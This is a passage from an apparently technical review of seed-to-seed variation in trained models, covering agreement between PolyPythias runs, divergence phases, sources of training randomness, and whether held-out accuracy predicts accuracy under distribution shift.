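Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models choose the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If each question has four options and both models choose each option equally often, p_e is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means the models choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

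In the PolyPythias models, each seed's agreement with the original run settled near a kappa of 0.5 after about 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps and stayed there, even though models of the same size generally had similar average accuracy across seeds.

Runs can have similar scores and still disagree on many questions if they guess on some of them. Suppose every run correctly answers the same half of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Each run scores about 62.5%. On a test of 2,000 questions, the scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points because lucky and unlucky guesses mostly cancel out. But two runs would agree only on the half they both answer correctly and on about a quarter of their guesses, which gives 62.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.5.

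More generally, if the runs have all learned the same share k of the answers and guess independently on the rest, kappa equals k. Weak models and hard questions therefore lower kappa even when the runs have learned the same things. If each run had instead learned its own random half of the answers, the scores would still be 62.5%, but kappa would fall to 0.25. Shared guessing biases raise kappa. If every run tends to pick the option with the most common words, the runs will agree on questions that none of them has learned to answer. Various mixtures of these effects could produce the observed kappa of 0.5, so it does not show how often the runs learned different things.

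Two findings from the PolyPythias suggest that guessing strongly affects agreement. On four of the eight benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, models of every size did no better than chance. Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy was only starting to rise. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were then choosing the same wrong default answers.

They also compared each finished model with its own earlier checkpoints. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, a model's answers agreed with its final answers at a kappa of roughly 0.5. Finished models from different seeds agree with each other about as well.

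Scores on gender bias tests varied considerably between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written items, rather than real differences in bias. One could test this by checking whether the seeds that score as most biased on one test also do so on another.

Training histories were similar too. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, based on statistics of its weights. Nearly all runs of a given size passed through the states in the same order and at about the same training steps. The exceptions were two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4. Their training losses spiked, they returned to earlier states, and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Ordinary validation would catch failures like these, so they are not examples of underspecification.

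### Seeds that diverge while their losses fall

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, since a model's probabilities can change a lot without changing its first choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size. They averaged the KL divergence over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases.

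| Phase | Training steps | What the models do | KL divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Give every token nearly the same probability | Barely changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is | Falls sharply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Start to use the context | Rises sharply |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Get better at learning from the prompt | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

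The third phase is surprising because the seeds move away from each other even though their losses fall throughout training, which means each is getting closer to the true distribution. This can happen if the seeds learn different things first.

For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of prefix. Only two words can follow each kind, and one of them does so 90% of the time. At first, models A and B give both words a probability of 50% after every prefix. Each model's loss is 0.69 nats, and the KL divergence between them is 0. Model A then learns the pattern for the first kind of prefix, and model B learns it for the second. Both losses fall to 0.51, but the divergence rises to 0.44. Once both models have learned both patterns, their losses reach 0.33 and the divergence returns to 0.

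Larger models reconverged faster in the fourth phase, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. One of the five seeds, seed 3, was among the two failed runs at 410 million parameters and appears in four of the ten possible pairs at that size. It may well have inflated the divergence there, so the advantage of larger models could be greater than measured.

Agreement also varied widely around the average, depending on the next token. The seeds came to agree closely where the next token was common or a function word such as "the" or "of". Where it was rare, they ended training further apart than they had started. This is partly because untrained models all spread their probability nearly evenly over the vocabulary, so they start out in close agreement. Still, after 300 billion tokens of training, the seeds' predictions had not converged in these places.

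However, a rare next token can follow ordinary text, as when a sentence about a small town continues with the town's unusual name. Fehlauer and colleagues sorted positions by the next token, not by how unusual the preceding text was. All of their main test text came from the Pile's validation set, which has the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment measures disagreement on familiar kinds of text and does not cover unprecedented prompts.

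The seeds followed broadly the same pattern on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but that collection has no checkpoints between initialisation and step 20,000, so it cannot show the earlier phases.

### What the seeds have in common

The same examples tend to be easy or hard for language models pretrained with different random seeds. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tracked individual examples through five pretraining runs. An example's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other examples.

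Seeds also agree well on grammar when the rules are clear and the models have learned them. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (October 2026), Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld rewrote simplified English sentences in 96 artificial languages with different word orders and word endings. They trained three seeds of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter decoder, on each language. They tested whether the models preferred correct sentences to slightly altered, incorrect ones, using 100 pairs for each of 34 grammatical phenomena. Mean accuracy was 88.4%.

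The measure of disagreement between seeds had a median of only 0.020, a mean of 0.061 and a 90th percentile of 0.160, so a minority of cases accounted for much of the disagreement. These cases tended to have low accuracy, as one would expect if seeds differ mainly on what they have not fully learned. But the test sentences followed the grammar of the training text, so the results are evidence of stability only on familiar rules.

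The models' internal processing is similar in some respects. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, ranked the tokens in a document by how much attention each receives from the model as a whole, and compared the rankings between models. The correlation between Pythia models trained with different random seeds was 0.78 at 14 million parameters and about 0.95 at 410 million. Agreement within the Pythia group fell when the input was scrambled text or random tokens.

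These correlations are not entirely independent evidence of stability. Maiorca and colleagues proved that, under a smoothness assumption, two models with similar next-token probabilities also respond similarly to small changes in each input token. They found that attention approximates a model's sensitivity to these changes, so similar attention may largely follow from similar predictions.

Individual neurons match much less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Those that did usually had a clear interpretation.

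The two results are compatible because networks can compute similar functions while distributing the computation differently across their neurons. Coarser measures again show similarity. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech, from the PolyPythias' internal activations, and the classifiers performed about equally well across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped how the attention heads of a model with 3 million parameters contribute to predicting different kinds of token. The maps looked very similar across four seeds, though some details differed.

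### Larger models and less familiar text

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published the largest comparison so far. It covers separately seeded models from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi collections. Delphi, a suite from the open model-building community Marin, has groups of three separately seeded models, ranging from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters.

Their measure of disagreement relies on pooling. They average the log-probabilities that several runs give to each token, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The disagreement, which they call the spread, is

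spread = average loss of the runs − loss of the pooled prediction

If all the runs make identical predictions, pooling changes nothing and the spread is zero. Suppose only two words are possible, and two runs assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct one. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The pooled prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, so the spread is 0.51 nats. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also found that pooling models with nearly equal losses lowered the loss, so those models must have been making different predictions.

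The formula implies a limit on disagreement. No prediction can have an expected loss below the irreducible entropy of the text, so the spread cannot exceed the runs' average excess loss above that minimum. As models approach the minimum, they must agree more closely on text like the test text. This limit, like next-token loss itself, does not cover prefixes that never appear in the text.

In practice, disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the models on web pages from August 2026, to reduce overlap with their training data, and found that disagreement is roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.14 and 0.20 for the separately seeded collections. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by about 27 to 37%, and halving it would take 32 to 150 times as many parameters. At the rate they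 fitted for Delphi, the 9.7-billion-parameter models disagree a little over half as much as those with 447 million.

As models grow, disagreement between seeds also shrinks more slowly than the rest of the avoidable loss, so it seems to make up a growing share of that loss. The size of the share depends on an uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss. Disagreement may shrink slowly partly because it falls most slowly at positions where the next token is hard to predict, and these positions account for more of the disagreement in larger models.

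The spread was larger on specialised material, which included music notation, chess games, chemical formulas written as text, and mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean. In some cases it was several times as large as on ordinary text, though it still fell as the models grew. These tests are the closest the experiments come to a stress test for base models, but the material isn't strictly new to the models, because large web corpora usually contain some chess games and computer code.

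Much of the disagreement seems to originate early in training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models that shared the first part of a run and then read the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted curve, models that share the first half of a run disagree about 63% less than fully independent ones. This supports McCoy and colleagues' expectation that their 100 copies of BERT would have varied more if they had pretrained each one separately.

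Fewer measurements exist for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues' comparison of individual answers and Fehlauer and colleagues' results on rare tokens both stop at 410 million parameters. The ten-seed comparison of benchmark scores stops at 7 billion, and the measurements of spread between three seeds stop at 9.7 billion. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters, according to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, but *Meta Models* (2026) lists only one run with that much compute, so there is no second seed to compare it with.

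No published study of models above 9.7 billion parameters has measured how much separately pretrained seeds agree, on either familiar or unfamiliar text. Madaan and colleagues' wider survey of benchmarks included public models with up to 236 billion parameters. Most people also use such models only after fine-tuning for chat, which could increase or reduce agreement between seeds.

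## Why identical training procedures reach different solutions

Runs of the same pipeline differ because of random choices that have nothing to do with the task, and training can amplify even tiny differences. The odds of reaching a particular solution still depend on the model's size, the data and the optimizer.

### Where chance enters a run

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the main sources of randomness in training. Initial weights are random because neurons that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. The order of examples matters because the optimizer calculates each step from a small batch, so a different order produces different steps. Many pipelines also randomly flip or crop training images, or use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step to discourage memorisation.

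Hardware is another source of variation between runs, and fixing the random seed doesn't remove it. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. The order affects the result because computers round after every addition. With rounding to three digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, nondeterministic arithmetic changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Developers could turn off this nondeterminism in the software library tested, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%.

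To compare the sources, Summers and Dinneen trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed. In a further test, they changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The networks were about 90% accurate.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two networks disagreed |
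|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Rounding errors alone made the networks differ about as much as new initial weights did, and combining these sources of variation added almost nothing. The networks disagreed about half as much as their error rate allowed. In a small language model, new initial weights led to 17.3% disagreement, and a one-bit change led to 17.7%. These figures come from images and text similar to the training data, so they show how easily training runs diverge, but not how the resulting models behave under distribution shift.

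### How a tiny difference grows

Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in one of two copies of a network, then trained both in exactly the same way. After one pass through the training data, the copies' held-out accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three, but had shrunk to 0.12 by the end of training, after 500 passes. Networks that differ in this way still give different predictions for about a tenth of the held-out images.

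The difference can grow because each step depends on the current weights. Suppose two copies differ by a small amount δ in one weight, the optimizer's step size is η, and the loss has curvature h in that direction. After one step of gradient descent, the difference is approximately

(1 − ηh) × δ

The value of h is positive in a valley and negative on a ridge. With η = 0.1, the difference shrinks by 10% per step where h = 1 and grows by 10% per step where h = −1. After 200 steps at h = −1, a difference of 0.0000000005 would grow to about 0.1.

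When a linear classifier is trained with the usual loss, its loss surface has no ridges separating different solutions. Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such a model, and none of its test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when in training a small change matters. They trained an image network for a while, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks with the same batches, the same random image changes and deterministic arithmetic. The two networks finished identical if the copy's weights were left unchanged, so any divergence had to come from that one change. They compared the finished networks mainly by the loss barrier between them, which Juneja and colleagues also used to compare the copies of BERT.

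Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Using a wider, shallower network and increasing the step size more gradually at the start made training more stable, but didn't eliminate the early sensitivity. Neither the barriers nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially, so the formula above explains how a difference can grow but doesn't predict how fast.

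The barriers could in principle separate networks that compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to match as closely as they could, but the barriers didn't fall. A better matching method might still lower the barriers, though Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Summers and Dinneen kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies differed almost as much as when that source had varied from the start, which seems to contradict the finding that sensitivity fades early. But they let the source vary for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, not barriers, and networks with no barrier between them can still answer individual examples differently. The early steps may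 therefore determine which basin a run ends in, while later randomness continues to change individual answers.

Pretrained networks are far less sensitive than new ones, but longer pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from several stages of its pretraining, and on two of the five tasks, both natural language inference, the barriers were largest when they started from the final stage. They also found that longer pretraining could reduce stability in OLMo, a decoder with a billion parameters, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

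Training a large model twice with the same seed can produce different models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a billion-parameter pretraining run with the same initial weights and data order. The new models behaved only slightly more like the original than models trained with other seeds did.

### No lucky initial weights

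If small early differences matter this much, initial weights that work well with one data order may not work well with another. Yang and Park tested this on their small models of city locations by combining the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the other runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights or its data order did in these new combinations. Liška and colleagues also found no especially favorable initial weights for their networks for chaining lookup tables.

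Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate the internal activations of a good one. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed groups of cities rose to 28% and 27%. When the poor models were trained to imitate the good model's next-token predictions instead, they agreed with it more closely on ordinary text, but their accuracy on mixed groups stayed at about 7%. The good model's advantage therefore lay in how it represented the cities internally, which its ordinary predictions barely reflected.

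### Succeeding and failing runs

On some tasks, small differences between runs lead to distinct groups of outcomes rather than a smooth range. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. The models wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, with markers to help them line up the digits, which made the task easier.

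At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one of runs that could add the longer numbers and one of runs that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, except for a sharp increase between two and three layers.

Suppose successful training runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The mean score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size may see a sudden new ability, steady failure, or a decline. Training with a few seeds only partly helps, because if 30% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about a third of the time.

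Zhao and colleagues' scoring could exaggerate the split, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy per digit would get 13% of 40-digit answers right, and one with 99% accuracy would get 67%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which has no such cut-off, and still found two clusters.

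A model also needs some minimum capacity before any run can succeed. Zhao and colleagues put this at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in a deeper model. On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, every one-layer model failed on sequences of length 60 despite near-perfect accuracy at training lengths of up to 30. As the counting models became wider, the share of successful runs fell and then rose, while the average score of the successful runs kept improving.

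### Eighty partly reinitialized models

Zhao and colleagues looked for similar clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Repeating its pretraining would have been too expensive, so they replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. They did this 80 times, with different random values each time.

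The half-billion-parameter model's results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture. At 5%, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better, as did all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 10%. The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU, but the ordinary language-modelling loss, which averages over general text, had a single peak and did not show the split.

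Partial reinitialization only approximates separate pretraining. All 80 runs inherited the same lower layers, so the experiment can't show how much those layers would differ between separate pretraining runs. It could also exaggerate the variation, since the reinitialized models had only a short period of further training to recover. The two clusters differ mainly in whether the model relearned an answer format that was present in its new training data. The result shows that chance can determine whether a real language model acquires a skill, but it doesn't test behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

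### How data shift the odds

Training examples can change which rule a model learns even when they don't directly test that rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) returned to the task of turning statements into questions, which a model can do by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Every question in their training data was consistent with both rules. They varied a second set of examples, in which the model only had to repeat a statement.

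Some of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb (centre embedding), as in "The boy who has left will call". In the others, any extra clause came at the end, as in "The boy will call the girl who has left". Qin and colleagues trained Transformers with 50 seeds on each mixture of the two types, and all had perfect held-out accuracy. Without centre-embedded statements, all 50 failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule, the correct one in English. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly tended to follow it.

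Qin and colleagues suggest that centre embedding makes it less useful for a model to rely on a simple word-order rule, such as matching a verb to the nearest preceding noun. That rule usually works when extra clauses come only at the end of a sentence. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to keep track of two subjects and their verbs, which is easier if it represents the sentence's grammatical structure. Once it represents that structure to repeat statements, it can also use it to form questions.

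Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made the outcome less predictable. Some runs settled on one rule and scored close to 0% or 100% on sentences where the rules differ. Others kept swinging between high and low scores on these sentences during training, although their held-out accuracy stayed stable. Stopping such a run slightly earlier or later could therefore produce a model that behaves differently but has the same held-out score.

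Increasing the variety of sentence structures can make runs less consistent before it makes them more consistent. With fewer than 5 structures among the centre-embedded statements, training was stable, but the models applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, runs reliably settled on the main-auxiliary rule.

Larger models can also disagree more sharply about a rule, even though average disagreement between base models falls with size. Zhao and colleagues trained models on the same question task with 80 seeds, using mostly centre-embedded statements. Three-layer models scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models had enough capacity to follow one rule consistently, but the seed still affected which one they followed.

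Because data change only the odds of reaching a particular solution, a single comparison can mislead a developer about whether new data helped. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested a method that trains a language model briefly on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text, using three seeds for each setup. Among the 48 setups with their smallest models, the method helped under all three seeds in 20, hurt under all three in six, and gave mixed results in 22. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, it would help under all three seeds in about six setups by chance. The method therefore probably helps in some setups, but a single run often wouldn't show which.

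Results were more consistent in a larger model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that, at 3 billion parameters, the effect on each category of downstream task had the same sign in all three seeds, but the effect on the grammar test BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

### How the optimizer shifts the odds

The training algorithm can favour some solutions even among models whose loss is close to the minimum. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested this with models that fill in missing words, as BERT does. They generated the text from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196.

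Liu and colleagues trained one model normally and another with an added objective meant to make its internal activations less useful for later tasks. Their losses were nearly identical, at 3.204 and 3.206. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to identify hidden grammatical categories. On one task, the normal model scored 89.9% and the other 83.1%. On a harder task, they scored 49.2% and 42.3%. A classifier trained on the correct next-word probabilities scored only 71.2% and 39.7%, so even perfect predictions would have been less useful for these tasks than the normal model's activations.

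Liu and colleagues attribute the normal model's advantage to flatness, meaning that small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. They measured this by adding up the curvature of the loss in all directions, which gave about 8 for a normal model and 19 for a sabotaged one. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) drifts towards flatter solutions after it reaches the minimum. This happens because text is never fully predictable, so each batch keeps changing the weights, and the changes are largest where the loss is most curved. In the experiments, further training after the loss had converged improved accuracy by 1.6 and 4.0 points on two datasets as the solutions became flatter.

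The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer. Liu and colleagues also tested mainly on data from the training distribution. Their results show that models with equal loss can differ in what they have learned, but not that flatter models perform better under distribution shift.

Different optimizers can reach different solutions. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. When allowed to fit the training data extensively, the quasi-Newton method found deeper minima that stochastic gradient descent didn't reach, but these solutions did worse on test data. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that developers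 should choose an optimizer partly for the kind of solution it favours, as they already do with architectures.

### When every run agrees

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to favour simpler solutions among those that fit the data. A strong enough bias can lead every run to the same solution, whatever its seed, but the simplest solution that fits the data may not be the correct one.

In a simplified bracket language, Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest perfect solution counts opening and closing brackets using only two neurons' worth of features. Other perfect solutions combine many random features and memorise the answers. The counting solution also works on a later task with sequences that break the language's rules, so a preference for flat, simple solutions helps in this case.

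Training runs can also agree on a wrong solution. In Qin and colleagues' experiment without centre embedding, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule because a simpler word-order rule fitted all their training data. Anyone who treated agreement between seeds as a sign of reliability would have trusted these models. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT also all failed on passive sentences.

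Which rule is simpler also depends on the rest of the training data. The word-order rule is simpler for a model that only has to form questions, but a rule based on grammatical structure may be simpler for one that must also reproduce centre-embedded sentences. This would explain why the runs split on mixed data. If neither rule is clearly simpler overall, small differences early in training can determine which one a model learns. Qin and colleagues found results that fit this explanation, although they didn't measure the complexity of the two solutions directly.

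### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

The near-optimal set F* doesn't specify how often a pipeline returns each model in the set. Two pipelines with the same F* could behave very differently if one returns a word-order rule in 1% of runs and the other in 99%.

Specially constructed examples, such as Reizinger and colleagues' counterexample on in-context learning or Liu and colleagues' sabotaged model, don't show how likely a behaviour is. Estimating that requires running the actual pipeline repeatedly.

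Repeated runs can miss rare outcomes. If a behaviour appears with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is

(1 − p)^n

If each run has a 5.8% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent runs is 5%. Fifty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The estimate also applies only to the pipeline that produced the runs, since a different data mixture, model size or optimizer can change the failure rate. A developer who can afford only one large pretraining run can't tell from that run alone whether its behaviour is typical.

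## When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

On many datasets, a model that does better on held-out data from the training distribution also does better on shifted data, and by a predictable amount. This is good evidence for choosing models by held-out accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) gathered much of it in *Accuracy on the Line* by training more than 3,000 models and testing them on both kinds of data.

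### A line through a thousand models

The models ranged from simple nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, to modern neural networks. For each shift, Miller and colleagues plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on the shifted data. After they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, the points often lay very close to a straight line.

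The probit transform converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point that has that share of the curve's area to its left. Statisticians write it Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. The line has the form

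Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

For example, researchers collected the photographs in CIFAR-10.1 by closely following the original procedure for CIFAR-10. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope a of 0.842 and an intercept b of −0.216 for this shift. A model with 80% held-out accuracy should therefore score about 69% on the new photographs, one with 90% about 81%, and one with 95% about 88%.

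The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
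| Wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Photographs from new camera sites | 66 | 0.881 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, training longer, adding more data of the same kind and changing the model size all affected held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift, but the linear relationship between the two stayed the same. A developer who expects a shift where this relationship holds can pick the model with the best held-out accuracy.

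Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on a simple model of the data. Two classes of points are centred at μ and −μ, with random scatter of size σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, this gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ|θ|)

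The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so θ·Δ is usually close to zero.

The explanation also suggests when the line should fail. An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to oppose it, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their random-feature network. The line can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the data's covariance. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs.

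### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting this line takes labelled examples from the shifted distribution, which developers often lack. Baek and colleagues found that developers could use agreement instead. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so measuring it takes no labels. The agreements between pairs of neural networks lay on a line exactly when the networks' accuracies did, and the two lines were nearly the same.

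The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on held-out data and on unlabelled shifted data.
2. Apply the probit transform and fit a line through the pairs. A poor fit is a warning that held-out accuracy may not predict accuracy under this shift.
3. Put each model's held-out accuracy into the equation of that line.

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 90% held-out accuracy, it predicts 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, while the line fitted with labels predicts 80.6%. A refined version, which also uses each model's agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on satellite images. On two datasets where the line fitted poorly, the average error was about 5 points.

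Baek and colleagues don't explain why the two lines match. The match holds between networks of different architectures, but not for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

The method needs models that make different mistakes. If they all made the same mistakes on shifted data, they would agree as often on that data as on familiar data, and the method would predict no loss of accuracy. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights might well make the same mistakes. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested this by varying one thing at a time: the initial weights of the final layer, the order of the data, or the subset of data used. The table gives the average error of the estimates, as a percentage of the true score.

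| What varied | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when models started from different initial weights. When models differed in the order or subset of their training data, they agreed too often on the shifted data, which made the accuracy estimates too high. Data order mattered as much as initial weights in Summers and Dinneen's networks, but those networks were trained from scratch and for much longer.

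Saxena and colleagues also fine-tuned language models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and found that all the models lay on one line. Combining different families with different initial weights reduced the error on SNLI, another collection of natural language inference pairs, to between 2% and 3%. The method was unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, and Saxena and colleagues did not test long written answers.

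### Lucky seeds on ordinary test data

The line compares models of very different quality, but underspecification concerns models that are nearly equal. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, studied such models by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same pipeline. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart.

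Most of that gap was luck. Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves and picked the quarter of networks that did best on one half. On the other half, those networks beat the average by only 0.02 points.

A network's true accuracy is what it would score on an endless supply of similar photographs. To estimate how much this varies between seeds, Jordan started from the same split of the variance that Zhou and colleagues applied to HANS. With C_i again marking whether a network gets example i right,

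variance of true accuracy = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ_i Var(C_i)]

where n is the number of test photographs. The subtracted sum is the variance that the test scores would have if the networks' errors on different photographs were independent. On CIFAR-10, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. That leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.03 points, whereas almost none of the variation on HANS was noise of this kind.

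Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that seeds barely matter. One was unstable fine-tuning. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the true standard deviation across seeds was 0.21 points for the standard version of BERT and 2.08 for the large version. The other was distribution shift, which Jordan tested with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | True standard deviation between seeds (points) |
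|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

These figures exclude the noise from finite test sets, so they are strong evidence that models of nearly equal accuracy diverge under shift. But the divergence is modest, since two of these networks would typically differ by about 0.3 points on drawings.

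A network's score on one test set also barely predicted its score on another. R² was below 0.01 for every pair of test sets except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain sketch-like images and had an R² of 0.14. Noise explains part of this. Only about 8% of the variance in ImageNet scores reflected true differences between networks, so even if true accuracies were perfectly related, the R² between ImageNet and another test set would have been at most 0.08.

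### How both findings can be true

A strong correlation across very different models can coexist with almost none among near-equals. Suppose every model loses 10 points under shift, plus or minus a deviation of its own, and these deviations have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the models' held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, then

R² = 10² / (10² + 1²) = 0.99

If the models are repeated runs whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, then

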